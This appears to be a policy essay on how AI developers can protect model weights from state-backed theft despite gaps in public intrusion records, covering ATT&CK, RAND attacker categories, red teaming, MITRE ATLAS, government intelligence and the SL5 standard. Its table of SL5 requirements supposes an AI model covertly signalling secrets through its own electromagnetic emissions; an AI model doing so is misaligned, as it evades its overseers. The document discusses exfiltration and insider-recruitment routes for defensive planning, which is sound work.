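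The decline does not show that the companies object to imitating known groups, since several of them have joined PIVOT, which also imitates known state hackers and criminals. The British testing firm SE Labs announced PIVOT in September 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027. PIVOT separates products that only detect an attack from those that stop it, so its results should make it harder to mistake detection for protection. But products' performance against unfamiliar methods will remain largely untested.

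### The few public intrusions at AI developers

ATT&CK would be more useful to AI developers if it contained many attacks on companies like them. Few such attacks are public, and these are among the best documented:

| Incident | What the person obtained | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023: an engineer copied confidential files | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Criminal charges in March 2024 |
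| OpenAI, early 2023: a hacker got into an internal forum | Details of the company's AI technology | Journalists, in July 2024 |
| Hugging Face, 2024: an intruder reached its platform for hosting applications | Possibly some of the passwords and keys that users had stored there | The company, in May 2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026: contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform | A key that let them use unreleased models for about two weeks | Among other accounts, Anthropic's August risk report |

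Poireault also quotes the head of SE Labs on attacks by autonomous AI agents that affected Hugging Face. Information has leaked without an intrusion, too. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses.

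Competitors may also copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, which requires access to the product but not to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying its models. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft of weights to become relatively more attractive as it closes off such routes, so the small number of past thefts is a poor forecast of future ones.

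The cases show that suppliers, employees and poorly protected side systems are real ways into an AI developer. Google's engineer and Anthropic's contractors started with legitimate access, which supports Rob Joyce's view that intruders rarely need a zero-day. But defenders can learn little about states from these cases. OpenAI believed its hacker was a private individual, and it told its staff about the break-in but not the public. None of the four accounts in the table names a state's hacking group, so under its own rules MITRE could not use any of them to add a technique to such a group's page.

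The list may also over-represent failed attempts. Anthropic could report that its contractors never reached the weights and that it ended their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. A developer that had lost its weights to a state would find the theft much harder to disclose, and might not know about it.

A short calculation shows how little the absence of a public theft can prove. Suppose that ten developers have each held valuable weights for four years, and that no theft of weights by a state has become public. If such thefts occur r times per developer per year, and each becomes public with probability p, the chance of hearing about none is

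e^(−40rp)

This stays above 5% as long as r is less than about 3/(40p). If every theft became public, the silence would make a rate above one theft per developer every 13 years unlikely. If one in ten became public, three thefts per developer every four years would still be plausible. With the invented figures for the top-tier state (a 5% chance of detection, then a 5% chance of publication), the limit is 30 thefts per developer per year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, so the silence would not rule out any plausible rate.

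Evidence from other industries fills only part of the gap. AI developers use the same laptops, cloud services and login systems as other companies, so many attack techniques will carry over. But getting stolen weights out may look different. Much of the espionage in ATT&CK involved emails and documents, whereas Anthropic says its weights run to several terabytes. A state might have to spend weeks moving that much data unnoticed, or find a way to carry it out of the building.

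### Why common techniques still come first

The public record is still good evidence about criminals and most state groups, which reuse their methods against many victims. Setting ATT&CK aside to prepare for exotic attacks would therefore be a worse mistake for a developer than trusting it too much.

BC Security qualifies its own argument in a similar way. Ransomware gangs often keep using methods that defenders have already exposed, because many companies are still unprepared for them. Security products can also take months to catch up with a new report, so a test based on last month's report may reveal a weakness that is still open. BC Security also warns testers against the opposite extreme of choosing undetectable tools that the attacker in question would never use.

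Top-tier states benefit from neglected basic defences as much as any other attacker. Suppose an attacker could reach a developer's weights either by phishing an administrator, at a cost of $50,000, or by planting a device in the data centre, at a cost of $20 million. If the developer guards only against the device, phishing still costs only $50,000, which RAND's OC3 criminals can afford. If it stops the phishing instead, the cheapest route costs $20 million, which is twice the budget of an OC4 operation and which only an OC5 team could afford.

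## How a developer can correct for what the public record omits

A developer that has dealt with the common techniques still has to decide what to do about those missing from ATT&CK. It can adjust the catalogue's counts, use sources that don't depend on reported intrusions, ask a government for intelligence, or build defences that work whichever technique the attacker uses. Each remedy gets around at least one of the three filters (detection, publication and admission) but has its own bias.

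### Reweighting the counts

Pollsters who reach too few young people give extra weight to the ones who answer. A developer can treat ATT&CK the same way. If a technique has k records, and each use has a chance q of leaving one, attackers have used it about

k / q

times. In principle this undoes all three filters at once. In practice q is a guess, so it makes sense to try a range of values, as in this invented example.

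| Technique | Records, k | Guessed range for q | Estimated uses, k/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in with stolen credentials | 30 | 0.2% to 1% | 3,000 to 15,000 |
| Emailing a harmful attachment | 40 | 4% to 8% | 500 to 1,000 |
| Altering firmware | 1 | 0.01% to 1% | 100 to 10,000 |
| Bribing an employee | 0 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0 |

The method fails for bribery, because zero divided by any q is still zero. A technique has to be used about 3/q times before a record is 95% likely, so the empty row is compatible with 3,000 bribes if q is at the top of the guessed range and 30,000 if it is at the bottom.

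The estimate for firmware is almost as useless. The guesses for q differ by a factor of 100, so the estimates do too. The estimates also rest on a single record, and allowing for chance widens the range to about 3 to 56,000 uses.

In the first two rows, harmful attachments have more records than stolen credentials, but stolen credentials are at least three times as common under every guess in the range. A developer that trusts the ranges can therefore rank credentials above attachments without knowing the exact values. It cannot rank firmware or bribery without information from another source, which a better formula would not supply.

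### Asking experts what is feasible

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights can include attacks that never became public, because its experts could vouch for them. Fifteen of the 38 are digital break-ins of the kind ATT&CK describes, but the list also includes seven that involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover, and five that involve people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

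The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, based on how likely it was that a single operation could carry out the method against an average technology company with basic security. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, revised them, and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer that fears states needs to consider those eight, even though one planning only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

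The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain where a developer most needs them. The experts differed especially over side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's emissions, timing or power use, and over whether attackers have large numbers of zero-days. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods, so some scores may rest on only a few opinions.

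RAND's rule for resolving disputes may also push scores up. RAND set aside any opinion that public evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a category of attacker could not do something it had already done. But public evidence can rarely contradict a claim that a state can do something in secret. RAND, however, expected its assessments to be too low, because some methods are unknown even to experts.

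The scores also describe conditions in 2024. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have since found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, but anyone rating attacks on encryption today would have to consider them.

### Hiring attackers

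A developer learns of its red team's findings directly, so they do not go through any of the three filters. *Survivorship Bias and Red Teaming*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, argues that a mature red team should look for new exploits and for threats that ATT&CK leaves out. Other staff can check the defences against known techniques.

Such tests reveal a particular company's weaknesses, which records of intrusions at other companies cannot do. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on security hiring at AI companies, reports second-hand that testers probing a third-party system at Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay data within 12 hours. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), also a second-hand account, reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's Security Level 3, which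 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders.

Tests can also replace some of the guesswork in reweighting. If a red team uses a technique 50 times and the company's defenders notice five, the chance of detecting that technique at that company is roughly 10%, at least for attackers like the red team.

A red team is unlike most attackers at the top of RAND's scale. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years of labour, while an OC5 operation of 1,000 people over three years puts in 3,000. Testers also cannot blackmail an engineer or break into a supplier that has not agreed to the test. RAND narrows the gap by asking for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code at Level 3, and for testers with experience of intelligence agencies at Level 4. Even so, a successful break-in is much stronger evidence that a system is vulnerable than a failed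 attempt is that it is secure.

### Research, ATLAS and leaks

Published research can describe an attack before anyone catches an attacker using it, as it did with altered drive firmware and forged sign-in tokens. But researchers favour new attacks and equipment they can afford to take apart, so they probably do less work on the expensive hardware in AI data centres. They also describe many attacks that nobody will ever use.

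MITRE runs a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, with looser admission rules than ATT&CK's. According to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), ATLAS draws its case studies from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. ATT&CK no longer accepts such exercises as evidence. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes an April update that made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, countermeasures and case studies. Users can also filter techniques by maturity, which helps them tell laboratory results from attacks that have happened.

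ATLAS also has a private channel. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE shares anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors. These contributors can learn of incidents that were never published, but only if the victim noticed the incident and chose to submit it.

ATLAS's main limitation for protecting weights is that it concentrates on attacks that exploit the peculiarities of AI, while only five of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are specific to AI. The contributors the project thanked in 2026 were mostly banks, security companies and other businesses that use AI. They included Microsoft but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

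MITRE does not accept leaked documents as sources, but they can reveal operations that nobody detected. A developer can use them directly or rely on security companies' analyses, though employees with American security clearances should take legal advice before opening classified files. The leaks are old, and they are skewed in a way that is awkward for an American company, because the most advanced tools in them are American.

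### What governments offer

Intelligence agencies can find intrusions that victims missed, and can tell a company things they would never publish. In the United States, the main offer to AI developers dates from 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, the Pentagon and other agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

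- threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- research that companies cannot do alone
- better security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The wording commits the agencies to very little. The law firm Crowell's analysis, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, notes that the scheme is voluntary, and the memorandum gives companies no enforceable rights. The same is true of an executive order signed three days earlier. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order asks developers to share certain new models with the government before release and calls for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity.

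A company's relations with the government may also affect what it learns. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this covers companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and links the provision to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company that loses its contracts might keep its briefings.

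Responsibility for all this is still unsettled. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would open up a range of federal services and tools, but the government had not done so by August (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. CISA, which helped investigate and publicise the BRICKSTORM intrusions, has no visible role in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

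In the best-documented recent exchange, information mostly went from the developers to the government. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of breaking encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

Only people with security clearances can receive classified briefings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have been hiring from the intelligence agencies. Huxiu describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator who must hold an American clearance. It adds that a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board and that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. But a cleared investigator who learns that a state can break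 into a certain network switch may not be allowed to tell the engineers why they should replace it.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) warns that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities will "remain locked behind highly classified walls". Her main concern is the misuse of AI, particularly in biology, but intelligence about theft is also highly classified. She adds that trust between the government and AI companies is low, after officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

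Even a company with full access would get a partial picture. An agency can share only what it has noticed, and it may stay silent about an intruder it is still watching. It is also unlikely to describe its own best methods, though they would be the closest available guide to what an equally capable rival can do. So while a warning from an agency deserves attention, the lack of one is weak evidence of safety.

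### Defences that don't depend on the technique

All of these sources help a developer add techniques to its list. The developer can instead ask what every theft of weights must involve, however the thief gets in. Someone or something has to reach a copy and then get several terabytes of data out.

The most developed plan of this kind is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for RAND's Security Level 5, the level meant to withstand OC5 operations. It comes from a non-profit task force whose participants include AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and from Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, though they do not necessarily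 endorse all of it.

The draft puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that use them. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, and the limit is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

The arithmetic is simple. Sending out weights of size S at a maximum rate r takes at least

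S / r

For weights of 5 terabytes, or 40 trillion bits, the result depends heavily on the limit.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send out 5 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 463 days |

These times are the same whether the intruder has a zero-day, a forged token or a stolen password, but they do depend on the size of the file. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need 116 days instead of 463. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons.

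That condition is hard to meet for a model that serves the public. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text a second, far too few for millions of customers. The draft is mainly for a company whose most valuable models do research internally. It suggests saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only combined results. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were extremely useful and cheap or ineffective and ruinous for normal work.

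Reducing the number of people with access also works without knowledge of the attacker's methods. Suppose a foreign service has a 0.1% chance of recruiting any given employee in a year, whether by bribery, blackmail or persuasion. With n people who could each take the weights alone, the chance that it recruits at least one is

1 − 0.999^n

This probability is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000. RAND's experts also disagreed about how far to reduce access, with some saying that weights could not be secure unless the number of people fell to the low tens and others thinking such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical. Requiring two people for every sensitive action also helps, because the intelligence service then has to recruit both.

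Spare copies need the same treatment. If a less secure copy of the weights exists somewhere else, an attacker can ignore the enclave.

None of these controls protects everything of value. According to RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, these insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even a very slow connection can transmit an idea that fits on one page.

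### Known techniques and assumed capabilities

Some of the draft's requirements address well-known attacks. Others make sense only if the attacker can do things that nobody has publicly documented, or has already beaten the other defences. The draft does not sort its requirements this way, but a reader can do so from its explanations.

| Requirement | Known technique it answers | Capability it assumes |
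|---|---|---|
| Double doors at every entrance | Following an employee inside, or borrowing a pass | None |
| Inspection of hardware before use | Counterfeit or altered components | None |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions | An AI model that sends secret signals through its own emissions |
| Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers | Exploiting a flaw in one product | An unknown flaw in either device |
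| Two authorised people present at all times | Recruiting an insider | An agent who passes every background check |
| A hardware limit on outbound data | Sending stolen files over the network | An undetected intruder inside the enclave |

RAND's levels combine the two approaches. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the matching attack, which ties the countermeasure to a known method. But it also asked for two independent layers of security at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. RAND's reason for the four layers was that Level 4 attackers have access to many zero-days and to methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge.

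Extra layers of defense help much less if they are not independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each layer, it has about a 6% chance of getting through four independent layers and a 0.4% chance of getting through eight. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single unknown weakness defeats every layer at once, such as a flaw in a chip they all use, the chance of getting through eight layers rises to about 5.4%, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 5%. This is why the draft calls for encryption devices from different suppliers.

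Assuming that attackers have capabilities missing from the public record also introduces bias, because the assumptions depend on what experts can imagine. No public test has shown how an SL5 system would fare against an OC5 operation, and a developer whose system failed might never find out.

### The cost, and whether it leaves any way to choose

Such security is expensive, and some of it does not exist yet. In 2024, RAND said that Level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want Level 5 to be available to developers by 2028 or 2029. They find that current AI chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, also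 calls for hardware that protects weights, and describes securing them against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field.

Daily work would also suffer. Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also expresses doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The June memorandum now allows for such help.

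Critics can object that this approach gives planners no way to decide what to buy first, because if they may always imagine a cleverer attacker, no defence is ever enough. The evidence settles so little that some of RAND's experts believed Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The draft assumes an OC5 operation, which is formidable but still cannot send 5 terabytes through a one-megabit-per-second connection in a week. Defences also differ in how many kinds of attack they hinder. A rule that detects one piece of malware stops one procedure, whereas a limit on outbound data slows every theft over the network, including those that use undocumented techniques. A developer can compare defences by how much they hinder and what they cost, without estimating how often states use each technique.

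Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, but a developer need not pay for all of it now. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to activate Level 5 security within six months of choosing to. RAND recommends finishing one level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to prepare. That exception matters for Level 5 because chip designers must include security features before manufacturing begins, and builders cannot easily add shielding to a finished data centre. A developer can delete spare copies of its weights this week, but if it may need chips with those features or a shielded data centre by 2029, it has to commit to them years ahead.
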